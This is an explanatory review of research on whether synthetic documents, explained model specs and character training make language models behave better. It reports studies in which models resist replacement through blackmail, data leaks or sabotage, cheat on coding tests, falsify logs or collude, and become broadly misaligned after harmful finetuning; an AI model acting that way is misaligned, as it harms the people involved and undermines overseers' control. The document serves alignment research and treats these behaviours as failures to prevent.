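Harmful finetuning had a very different effect. Researchers had already found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*. To test whether better pretraining text would prevent it, Tice and colleagues finetuned each of their four main models on three sets of conversations in which the assistant gives subtly harmful advice, one set each on medicine, investments and extreme sports. They then asked the models open questions on other subjects and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

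All four models became misaligned after training on each of the three sets, and none did consistently better than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model with aligned-AI documents recommended "absolute censorship" after training on risky investment advice. The filtered model called for strict enforcement of gender roles after training on bad medical advice. At this scale, the method did not prevent a little finetuning from bringing back misaligned characters, though one commenter on the December version had hoped that good pretraining could.

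The harmful finetuning also raised the models' misalignment rates on the original two-option dilemmas. This is some evidence that the dilemmas measure more than a preference for certain phrases, since the bad advice the models were finetuned on had nothing to do with AI systems or their overseers.

The two kinds of finetuning differ in whether the new examples conflict with what the model learned from the documents. Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples can sharply reduce how often a model follows its charter. After midtraining on the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of cases when the finetuning examples were consistent with both the charter and maximising profit. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

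Documents written for a different purpose may protect better against emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, wrote documents about AI systems that behave well except in a quarantine mode, marked by a new token. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, then finetuned it on harmful advice, using a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode. When the token was absent, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same finetuning and prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

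Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that needs no special documents, reduced risky advice more than the quarantine documents did and had a similar effect on the broader tests. In this method, developers tell the model during the harmful finetuning that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice on purpose, and they leave that instruction out afterwards. The results for the quarantine documents also didn't hold reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the ones from the finetuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that finetuning on synthetic documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking.

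## Do the gains reach larger models, realistic chats and agents?

Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models could choose between two written options, but they were too weak to work through long tasks with software tools. In March 2026, OpenAI published early results from testing the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its commercial models that reason in writing before they answer. The first author was Tomek Korbak, who had also led the 2023 experiments on tagged text.

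### The same documents in a reasoning model

The team made three versions of a model that had already been through ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 aligned-AI documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned-AI documents, and the third on neither. In one aligned-AI document, a film summary called "The Watcher Within", an AI monitor named Astra reviews another AI's code and chooses to be open about what it finds. One misaligned-AI document is a news feature about a monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw.

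All three versions then had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The team left out safety training because it could have amplified or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models did equally well on hard science questions and programming contests, so differences in ability can't explain differences in their behavior.

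### Results on questions, chats and agentic tasks

On the two-option questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the model trained with aligned-AI documents did best and the one trained with misaligned-AI documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. All three models chose the good option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had. A clear gap remained on these questions after reasoning post-training, although OpenAI writes in its summary that the harm from misaligned-AI documents tends to disappear at that stage.

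The team then ran seven chat evaluations, which are further from the documents. Three of them show the range:

- *Production deception* uses real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that the team had selected because they reliably led models to deceive the user. The model writes the next reply, and a second model checks its reasoning for deception.
- *The Alignment Generalization Benchmark* uses invented prompts from twelve fields, such as health, economics and law. Each involves a difficult tradeoff, long-term consequences or moral ambiguity, and graders look for things like respect for people's freedom to choose.
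- *Blackmail* is a staged scenario in which a human is about to replace the model, which gives it a strong incentive to blackmail them.

The two sets of documents led to similar scores on five of the seven evaluations. The model trained on aligned-AI documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on *misaligned*-AI documents did better on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark. On every chat evaluation, both models scored at least as well as the one trained on neither set, with substantial gains only on these two tests.

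The agentic evaluations included a selection of tests from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The rest were coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, for example because they demand an unachievable running time. The model with aligned-AI documents did best on Subagent Collusion and Log Falsification and worst on Long Document Verification. The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

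OpenAI reports one run for each condition. With this many tests, a few differences in either direction could easily be due to chance, so the averages are more informative than the individual reversals. One of the researchers who made the documents still found the results encouraging, because the effect on the questions lasted through heavy reinforcement learning and a few agentic scores improved. The researcher added that the dataset took only about three days of work.

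### Where the two studies differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or about 500 million when added late | 340 million tokens |
| Stage | Throughout, or late only | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Ordinary text mixed in | 99%, or half at the very end | None |
| Post-training | Finetuning and preference optimisation, with safety examples | Finetuning and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
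| Tests | Mainly two-option questions, answered with a letter | The same questions, chats and agentic tasks, with reasoning first |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The models rank in the same order on the questions the studies share. Tice and colleagues never tested realistic chats or agentic tasks, so OpenAI's results there don't contradict theirs. We still need to explain why the gap between the models shrank on the shared questions and why it didn't appear in the chats or agentic tasks.

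Training on nothing but the documents and leaving out safety training should both have made the documents' effect stronger, so these differences in the table don't explain why it was weaker. The number of tokens was also not far below the 500 million that Tice and colleagues added at the very end of training, which still had a large effect after post-training.

Two other differences could have shrunk the gap. First, a stronger model that reasons before answering can often work out which option its developers would want, whatever documents it trained on. Its score is then close to the maximum, so the documents can't improve it much. Second, reinforcement learning could have reduced the documents' effect. OpenAI changed the model, the post-training and the way of answering all at once, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Giving the same finished models the questions without letting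 them reason would be an easy way to check the first explanation.

### Salience and recognised tests

OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misconduct, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good conduct from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. If so, both sets of documents should raise scores by about the same amount compared with using neither, and on the chat evaluations they roughly did. Scores on six of the seven also rose during reinforcement learning, even though it included no safety training, so there was some improvement that the documents could have sped up.

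Salience can't be the whole explanation, though, because it clearly mattered which action the documents showed on the two-option questions. Salience also doesn't obviously explain why the benefit vanishes in agentic tasks, unless coding problems don't make the subject salient.

The study also lacks a control that would test the idea. The comparison model skipped midtraining, so nobody knows whether 340 million tokens of synthetic text about unrelated subjects, such as shipping or gardening, would also have raised the chat scores. A model may also learn much the same lesson from both sets of documents, since some of the misaligned-AI documents are cautionary. If so, documents that portray the misconduct favorably should make a model worse, but OpenAI didn't try any.

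Another explanation is that the documents taught the models to recognise tests. Many of them describe AI safety research, including staged dilemmas and monitoring, so a model trained on either set might be more likely to classify a situation as an experiment. If so, gains should be larger on artificial tests than in real conversations. The two substantial gains fit this prediction, since they were on invented prompts and a staged scenario, but Apollo's agentic tests are also staged and show no average gain. OpenAI raised this possibility but did not measure it.

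### Dose and timing

OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, though Anthropic has seen effects with far fewer. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems significantly reduced misconduct in their staged tests. In another study, Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents before finetuning it on 1,250 to 80,000 examples of good conduct. At every amount of finetuning, the model trained on the documents did better on agentic tests than one that was only finetuned.

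Baines and colleagues tested dose most systematically, using their shipping charter. The table shows how often models followed the charter when it conflicted with choosing the cheapest trading crew, after finetuning on examples that fitted both. The control models trained on unrelated documents. The last column gives the charter-trained models' rate when 2% of the finetuning examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter.

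| Model | Tokens about the charter | Follows charter | Control | With 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 39% | 29% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62% | 26% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 1 billion | 89% | – | 17% |

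The effect reaches larger models. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect at any dose, while the 110-billion-parameter model showed the largest. More documents helped at first, but going from 190 million tokens to a billion added nothing, and no dose gave much protection against the conflicting examples. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the control rates vary a good deal.

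This makes a low dose a less likely explanation for OpenAI's results but doesn't rule it out, because the charter documents all concern one narrow task. OpenAI's 230,000 documents came from a dataset built around 2,671 questions, or about 86 documents per question if spread evenly.

Using a larger model doesn't guarantee success either. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about "Python 4", a fictitious programming language with eight unusual rules. They then finetuned the models on code that used four of the rules. At every size, the models got better at those four and worse at the other four. O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine documents were similarly unreliable across model sizes.

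The documents may also have come too late. The best evidence for this comes from Minder and colleagues, who found that an early start helped on moral dilemmas even though the early and late models learned from exactly the same tokens. But those models had at most 3 billion parameters, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model like o4-mini, so OpenAI's data can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

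### Reinforcement learning and the starting point

Some researchers always expected later training to override anything a model learned from text about AI. In one sceptic's toy model, an assistant can adopt either a good or a bad persona. Writing about AI risk in the pretraining corpus might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, roughly a factor of four, but post-training applies so much more optimisation that it determines which one the assistant adopts.

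A simple calculation shows when the starting point should matter. Suppose a model behaves in one of two ways, with probability $p$ for the first, and they earn rewards $r_1$ and $r_0$. Reinforcement learning that follows the gradient of the average reward changes the log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0).$$

If cheating earns one point more than honesty, a model that starts out cheating 10% of the time takes about 13 units of training to reach 50%, while a model that starts at 1% takes about 108. Documents that made cheating ten times rarer would therefore delay its rise considerably, which may be enough if training stops in time, but they would not change the eventual result. If both behaviours earn the same reward, training leaves the initial tendency unchanged. Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores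 a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours increases its lead over the other when a third, unrewarded behaviour is also possible.

Baines and colleagues replaced finetuning with reinforcement learning on cases where the charter and the lowest price gave the same answer, so the reward favoured neither motive. The calculation above suggests that the charter-trained model should have kept its tendency, but when the model answered without reasoning, it ended up only about 8 percentage points more likely than the control to follow the charter. Both mostly chose the cheapest crew. One plausible reason, which the team didn't test, is that adding up a price is easier than applying seven clauses in order, so the price rule gave correct answers more often during training.

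When the model could reason first, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, and the effect shrank slightly over 256 training steps. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter word for word, used them to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. It still had the information from midtraining, but often didn't base its choice on it.

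In OpenAI's experiment, further reinforcement learning changed the chat scores more than the documents did, which also fits the sceptics' view. The gap on the two-option questions fits it less well, because it remained after that training. Kutasov and colleagues found a more durable effect in a smaller Claude model trained on documents about its constitution. The advantage lasted throughout subsequent reinforcement learning, and the model's conduct went on improving. But their reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

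Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements by itself when it targets good conduct. Training for skill at long tasks is the harder case, and Geodesic Research now thinks it may be the most critical source of misalignment.

### Other kinds of text

The last explanation is that fictional scenarios are the wrong kind of text. If so, the gains from other kinds of documents should carry over to agentic tasks, and there is some evidence that they do. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate in their tests from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

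So fiction itself is not the problem. The blackmail scenarios in the two studies also come from the same earlier research, and in OpenAI's version, training on aligned-AI documents gave better results than training on misaligned-AI ones. The two developers' results on these scenarios therefore agree, at least in direction.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt with Gemini 3 Flash, another commercial model. The team wrote blog posts, emails, forum threads and research papers about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, and trained the model on them before finetuning it on conversations that showed the same traits. It chose four tests that differed from this material:

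- A simulated therapy client with delusions tries to get the model to confirm them.
- The model works under pressure to meet a target and can do so by breaking a constraint.
- The model handles emails and faces a conflict over its goals or its autonomy.
- An AI auditor spends five turns trying to make the model violate a particular trait, changing tactics as it goes.

The conversations improved results on all four tests. The documents improved results on most of them, including when added to the conversations. General ability hardly changed. These tests are much closer to real use than two-option questions.

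The team worked for weeks before getting a positive result, and midtraining often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team suspects that one cause was a stock plot in the documents, in which somebody criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. The team removed such patterns, had a model criticise and rewrite each document, and started from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant. It didn't test these changes separately, so we don't know which of them mattered.

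These results make it more likely that OpenAI's choice of documents contributed to its negative result. Documents about a model's whole character may carry over better than documents about how another AI resolved a single dilemma. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind also finetuned their models on suitable conversations afterwards, and neither reports a controlled test of whether the documents' effect survives reinforcement learning aimed only at skills. The difference in results could therefore come from the documents or from the later training. Running OpenAI's post-training on a model midtrained with Anthropic's documents would help separate these explanations.

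### Calls to filter and generate text about AI

Some people have called on developers to act on the evidence now by generating millions of stories in which AI systems help and protect people, and by removing much of the writing about AI risk and hostile machines from pretraining data. They argue mainly that this is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so even a small reduction in risk would justify the cost.

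The case for filtering is weak, since removing text about AI made little difference after post-training, even in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding good examples has better support but also has critics. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model could recognise the examples as fabricated, because a language model wrote them and nothing else in the corpus refers to them. The post speculates that the model might then mistrust its developers. One reply to the post recommends telling the model openly that the stories are synthetic. It cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which the reliability of a document's supposed source had little or no effect on how well this kind of training worked. That evidence comes from current models, not the more capable ones the objection concerns.

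According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and those models behave much better in its tests than Claude 4 did. But Anthropic also improved its conversation data and reinforcement learning over the same period, so the documents can't be the only cause.

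## Does explaining the reasons for conduct make it generalise?

Examples of good conduct are usually consistent with more than one lesson. From a thousand conversations in which an assistant admits its mistakes, a model could learn to be honest or just to apologise. These lead to different behaviour when the model works alone and admitting a mistake would spoil its results.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to narrow down the possibilities by training the model on the reasons first. A model spec is a developer's statement of how its model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

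### Two explanations for one taste in cheese

To test the idea in a simple case, the team used conversations in which an assistant states its taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. An assistant could have such preferences because it favours things that are cheap and easy to find, because it favours American things, or for no further reason. The team wrote one spec around affordability and another around American culture, generated documents from each, and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set. The team then finetuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

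The two models ended up with different values. The affordability model preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations did not cover. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Models trained on the documents and then on ordinary instructions, without the cheese conversations, showed the same leanings less strongly.

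Bayes' rule gives an idealised account of what happened. Let $A$ stand for "the assistant likes affordable things", $U$ for "the assistant likes American things", and $D$ for the cheese conversations:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid U)}$$

The conversations are about equally probable under both explanations, so the last factor is close to 1, and adding more conversations leaves the odds set by the documents almost unchanged. The same rule may explain why a few conflicting examples had such a large effect in the shipping-charter experiment, where 164 examples favoured profit and all the others fitted both motives. If each of the 164 were only 5% more probable under the profit motive, together they would multiply the odds of that motive by about 3,000.

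### The cheese experiment in six models

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models from different developers and got weaker results. They point out that a model's final score is not enough to support the claim. Documents that praise American things could make a model more pro-American on their own, with no help from the cheese. The two stages have to achieve more together than they do separately. For a score $T$ that measures how strongly a model holds the value, this means

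$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither}) > 0.$$

In a made-up case, the documents alone raise the score by 10 points and the cheese alone raises it by 5. If both together raise it by 15, the sum of the separate gains, the result is zero and the documents did not change what the model learned from the cheese. If both raise it by 25, the result is the extra 10 points.

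| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4 points | **+16** |
| Gemma | **+12** | +4 |
| OLMo | −1 | **+9** |
| Qwen | −3 | +2 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+20** | +1 |
| Granite | **+8** | **+6** |

The six figures in bold are clearly above zero, and Gemma's result for America is borderline. The model with the largest effect for affordability showed almost no effect for America, and vice versa. The OLMo, Qwen and Nemo models trained on the documents about America ended up more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them.

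This replication used one training run per condition, and the team had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring code, so part of the inconsistency may be noise. But a method that reliably determined what a model learns from ambiguous examples should have worked for both values in more than one of the six models.

The quarantine experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is further evidence that documents can change what a model learns from later finetuning. Some of their documents were about AI systems that deceive people or serve malicious users in quarantine mode, not about risky advice. A 120-billion-parameter model trained on these documents still gave less risky advice outside that mode after harmful finetuning. The model apparently extended the explanation to a kind of misconduct that the documents did not focus on, although the method was unreliable at other model sizes.

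### From conversations to an agent facing replacement

Preferring one cheese to another requires no sacrifice from an assistant. For a harder test, Li and colleagues used staged scenarios in which a model works as a company's email agent and reads in the emails that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The good choice is to accept being replaced.

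The team wrote a spec about this kind of situation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the ends justify the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own end. The models trained first on documents about the spec, then on conversations with a single question and answer, which involved no tools or emails.

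The table gives the average misalignment rate for two open models with 32 billion parameters. The conversations here included written reasoning before each answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone also did much worse than the combination. The conversations alone achieved about a third of the improvement in Qwen2.5 and most of it in Qwen3.

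The documents can also replace some of the written reasoning. Models trained on the documents and then on conversations *without* reasoning did better than models trained only on conversations with it. This could be useful because developers read a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions, and a model trained directly on approved reasoning might produce it regardless of what it is about to do.

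The documents let Qwen2.5 reach the same result with about a fortieth as many conversations as it needed without them, and Qwen3 with about a tenth as many when the conversations included reasoning. The documents mattered less as the number of conversations grew. Towards 80,000, Qwen3 models with and without the documents both came so close to zero misalignment that this test could no longer detect a difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit may not persist in developers' much larger post-training runs, and that harder tests are needed to find out. Unlike the main results, the scaling results come from one training run per condition.

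The agentic result replicated better than the cheese result. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the published figures. Their own training runs gave 6% and 11%.

They then replaced some of the good answers with answers that went against the spec. With 2% bad answers, the rate rose from 6% to 31% for the Qwen2.5 model with documents, and from 44% to 65% for the model without them. The documents still helped a lot, but they didn't make the model less sensitive to bad answers. At 20% bad answers, the model with documents was back at 67%, the rate before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only at 80% bad answers.

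The original paper had reported a gentler rise. But in that part of the paper, the Qwen2.5 model with documents started at about 50% with no bad answers, although the paper's main result for the same condition was 5%. A model that starts at 50% has little room to get worse, so the method looked more robust than it is.

### Rules, explained rules and more rules

These experiments compare models trained with the documents to models trained without them, so they don't show that the *reasons* in the documents matter. A spec that only listed rules might have worked just as well. Developers take different approaches. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Claude's constitution relies more on explaining values and leaving the model to judge.

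Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules and what they require. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third was as long as the second, but broke each rule into many subrules instead of explaining it. They then trained models on equal amounts of text derived from each spec.

Both longer specs gave lower misalignment than the plain rules. So explanation helped, but so did more detailed rules. The clearest difference between them concerned what the team calls policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, a model might decide that a rule about protecting company data obliges it to stop the engineer who is about to replace it. (This example is invented.)

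| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This makes sense, because a model that has learned what a rule is for can less easily use the rule to defeat that purpose. But the figures come from an analysis of the models' written reasoning and cover only one of several ways a model can go wrong. They are good evidence that explanations reduce this failure, but weaker evidence that explanations work better than detailed rules in general.

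The difference between rules and reasons may also affect how to interpret the shipping-charter results, in which models applied the two clauses missing from their finetuning at most about half the time. The charter ranks crews by criteria such as their number of recent jobs and their position in a registry. The models that wrote the documents were instructed to make clear that a clerk applies a rule because its objective is to apply the charter exactly. That gives a model very little to reason from when it has to apply a clause it hasn't seen demonstrated. A charter with a rationale for every clause would be a fairer test of explained values, but nobody has published one.

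### The same good action, with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, studies the question through conversations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three staged scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. They collected about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, and kept only those in which the assistant declined to take the harmful action. This reduced the rate of harmful actions only to 15%, although every training transcript showed the right action in a very similar situation.

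Next they changed how the assistant explained itself by adding an instruction when generating the transcripts. It said to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training the model on the resulting answers. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. The difference also held when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data doesn't explain it.

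In a published example without the added instruction, an AI that inspects damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but spends most of its answer on the repair job and on why the rival's methods are unsafe. In a second example, with the instruction, an AI considers altering its own performance data. It calls this falsification, says the criterion it is judged by is flawed, and plans to raise the matter openly.

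The most efficient dataset resembled the tests less. It consists of conversations in which the *user* has a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security engineer at an electricity network wants to let automated defences act on a larger part of the grid without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, says that the operations teams and perhaps regulators should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broad automated audit.

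The model's explanations in the blackmail test also changed after this training. In one, it considered its options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and concluded that it should accept a shutdown the company's leaders had approved.

Improving the answers reduced misalignment far more than improving the questions did. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a Claude model was shown the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. The misalignment rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Skipping the step that rewrote users' questions raised the rate only to about 2%.

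Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results support this with some reservations, because the added instruction and the rewriting both changed the answers in several ways at once. The new answers gave more reasons, but also more strongly expressed particular values, such as openness and deference to people. A cleaner comparison would keep those values the same and vary only whether the assistant explains them.

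The advice data is also closer to the tests than its format suggests. The team started from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. They then asked for dilemmas in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight. The model therefore had to generalise from advising to acting and from plain chat to tool use, but not to a new moral subject.

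Some of the improvement did not require new reasons. In a separate experiment, the team started with reinforcement learning tasks set in plain chat, in most of which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak. They added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task. The model's conduct in the staged tests improved faster than it did without these additions. This supports the team's view that Claude 4 misbehaved partly because its safety training was nearly all ordinary chat.

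### Learning a constitution from documents

In the experiments with constitutional documents, the later finetuning used generic chat data, so any difference between the models came from the documents. A collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate kept falling as collections grew, up to 350 million tokens. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on stories, lowered the rate from 65% to 19%.

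Of the several kinds of document the team tried, texts that imitated ordinary pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, worked best. Some of these were critical of the constitution or neutral about it. The team also told the model that wrote the documents never to show an AI breaking the constitution, whereas many documents in the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment show an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it.

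Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with conversations by turning each document into a user's question and an answer containing the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer details about it. The two formats gave much closer results on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model is used to absorbing facts from documents, while in conversations it mostly learns how to use facts. A model trained on answers full of unfamiliar facts could learn that assistants make things up.

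Across these models, better recall of the constitution correlated with better conduct, but this is weaker evidence of internalised values than it seems. The models were trained on different numbers of document tokens, and training on more documents could improve both recall and conduct even if recall had no effect on conduct.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness improved a smaller Claude model's factual recall of the constitution without improving the values expressed in its open-ended answers, and the team can't explain why. The benefits of the documents lasted through this training, as did those of carefully written conversations about harmlessness or the model's own values.

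### Reciting traits before showing them

Google DeepMind saw a clearer gap between recall and conduct in its work on Gemini 3 Flash, whose early versions could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them. To measure recall, the team asked abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and had another model score how well each point in the answer matched the list of traits. Documents improved these scores much more than conversations did. The team got good results on conduct only after reworking the documents.

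One would expect this from the much smaller experiments with fictitious chatbots, where models could state a chatbot's task long before they could carry it out. A developer who tests only whether a model can state its values would therefore declare success too early.

The team also describes a model learning the wrong lesson from sensible examples. To teach Gemini when to act and when to check first, they wrote conversations in which a user asks something unclear and the assistant asks for clarification. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

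Every one of those examples was reasonable. But if the user's question is unclear in all of them, "always ask" predicts the training answers as well as "ask when the question is unclear" does, and it is the simpler rule. The team found that it helped a lot to mix in ordinary conversations in which the assistant simply answers, which "always ask" predicts badly. They suspect the documents they generated from a short list of traits had the same problem. The source text that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them.

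To find other patterns of this kind, the team had a language model read batches of training examples, list recurring features, and count how often each appeared in the whole set. Two features appeared in more than a fifth of the conversations. In one, the assistant opened by validating the user's feelings. In the other, its first sentence directly agreed or disagreed with the user. The team removed the examples with each feature in turn and retrained the model:

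- Emotional openings fell from 26% to 20% of the model's replies.
- Direct openings fell from 52% to 41%.
- The model was no more and no less likely to confirm a simulated therapy client's delusions.

The last result surprised the team, who had expected the emotional openings to make the model more willing to accept delusions. It also shows that a model can copy a habit from synthetic data without any effect on its safety scores, so such habits go unnoticed unless somebody examines the data.

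Damage to a model's abilities can also look like good conduct. Some early versions of Gemini lost the ability to use tools because the added conversations contained no tool calls. In a test where misconduct requires a tool, such a model appears to refuse, and may even give a false reason for not acting. The team found it easier to distinguish lost ability from good conduct after it began training a pretrained model on the documents instead of a finished assistant.

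### Why stories helped at Anthropic and not in the smaller models

Kutasov and colleagues got good results from fiction, while Tice and colleagues found that stories had far less effect than documents built around the study's test scenarios. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Story text | 14 million tokens, or 30 million added to other documents | 346 million or 881 million tokens |
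| Typical length | About 2,500 tokens in the larger set | About 12,000 or 170,000 tokens |
| Content | An AI acts on the constitution, and in many stories the narrator describes its thinking | A virtuous being or AI companion, often not the main character |
| Model | Claude models | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Training before the test | Ordinary chat finetuning | None |
| Test | Staged agentic scenarios | Two-option questions |

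Differences in the stories' content may explain the conflict. The amount of text can't, because the smaller models trained on at least ten times as much fiction. In Anthropic's larger set of about 12,000 stories, the AI shows what Anthropic calls good mental health. It sets boundaries, handles criticism of itself and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes what it thinks and feels. A long novel with a cheerful AI companion in the background gives the model much less information about how an AI decides what to do. Adding Anthropic's stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

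The model's ability probably matters too. Tice and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to apply lessons from everyday scenes to high-stakes choices. Many of Anthropic's stories were about ordinary conversations with users, and none specifically targeted blackmail, yet the Claude models behaved better in the blackmail test.

The tests may also account for some of the difference, because in each study the text that helped was similar in form to the test. If Claude fell back on dramatic stories about AI in the blackmail test, as Kutasov and colleagues think, fiction about good AI systems would help most on this kind of test. Tice and colleagues' questions are closer to short articles about AI safety, and article-like documents worked best on them.

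Anthropic's 14-million-token experiment also lacks a useful control. The comparison model was trained without the stories, so stories with no AI in them might have helped as well. The team says it doesn't know whether the focus on mental health is necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would work. Training one capable model on both sets of stories and giving it both tests would settle much of this.

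### What documents add to conversations

Conversations seem to change a model's behaviour more dependably than documents do. They improved scores on all four of Google DeepMind's tests, while the documents improved scores on most of them. In Anthropic's three scenarios, the advice conversations nearly eliminated misconduct without any documents. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) also used only chat data, and gave three small open models eleven different characters, including sarcastic, loving and secretly malicious ones.

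The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model answered questions in character, and preference optimisation made each small model favour those answers over its own. Each small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on all of them.

To measure the result without asking the models to describe themselves, the team told each one to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and another model guessed the trait from the reply. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training for the same character, the correlation was 0.87, so models from different developers had become much more alike. The trained characters also held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created by a system prompt or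 by steering. Most of this concerns manner, though. For example, a sarcastic model and a loving one both refuse to say where to buy steroids but word the refusal differently.

Documents are better for giving a model knowledge, and they can change what it learns from conversations afterwards. They can also change conduct without matching conversations, as the fall in Claude's blackmail rate to 19% shows. But that is still well above the rate Li and colleagues reached by combining documents with suitable conversations, though the models and test settings differed. OpenAI used no conversations demonstrating the conduct its documents described, which may partly explain why it found no gain in realistic settings.

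The two kinds of text overlap. The reflections that Maiya and colleagues' models wrote include encyclopedia-style biographies of themselves, which differ from documents only in format. Anthropic's advice conversations, like its documents, contain long explanations of principles.

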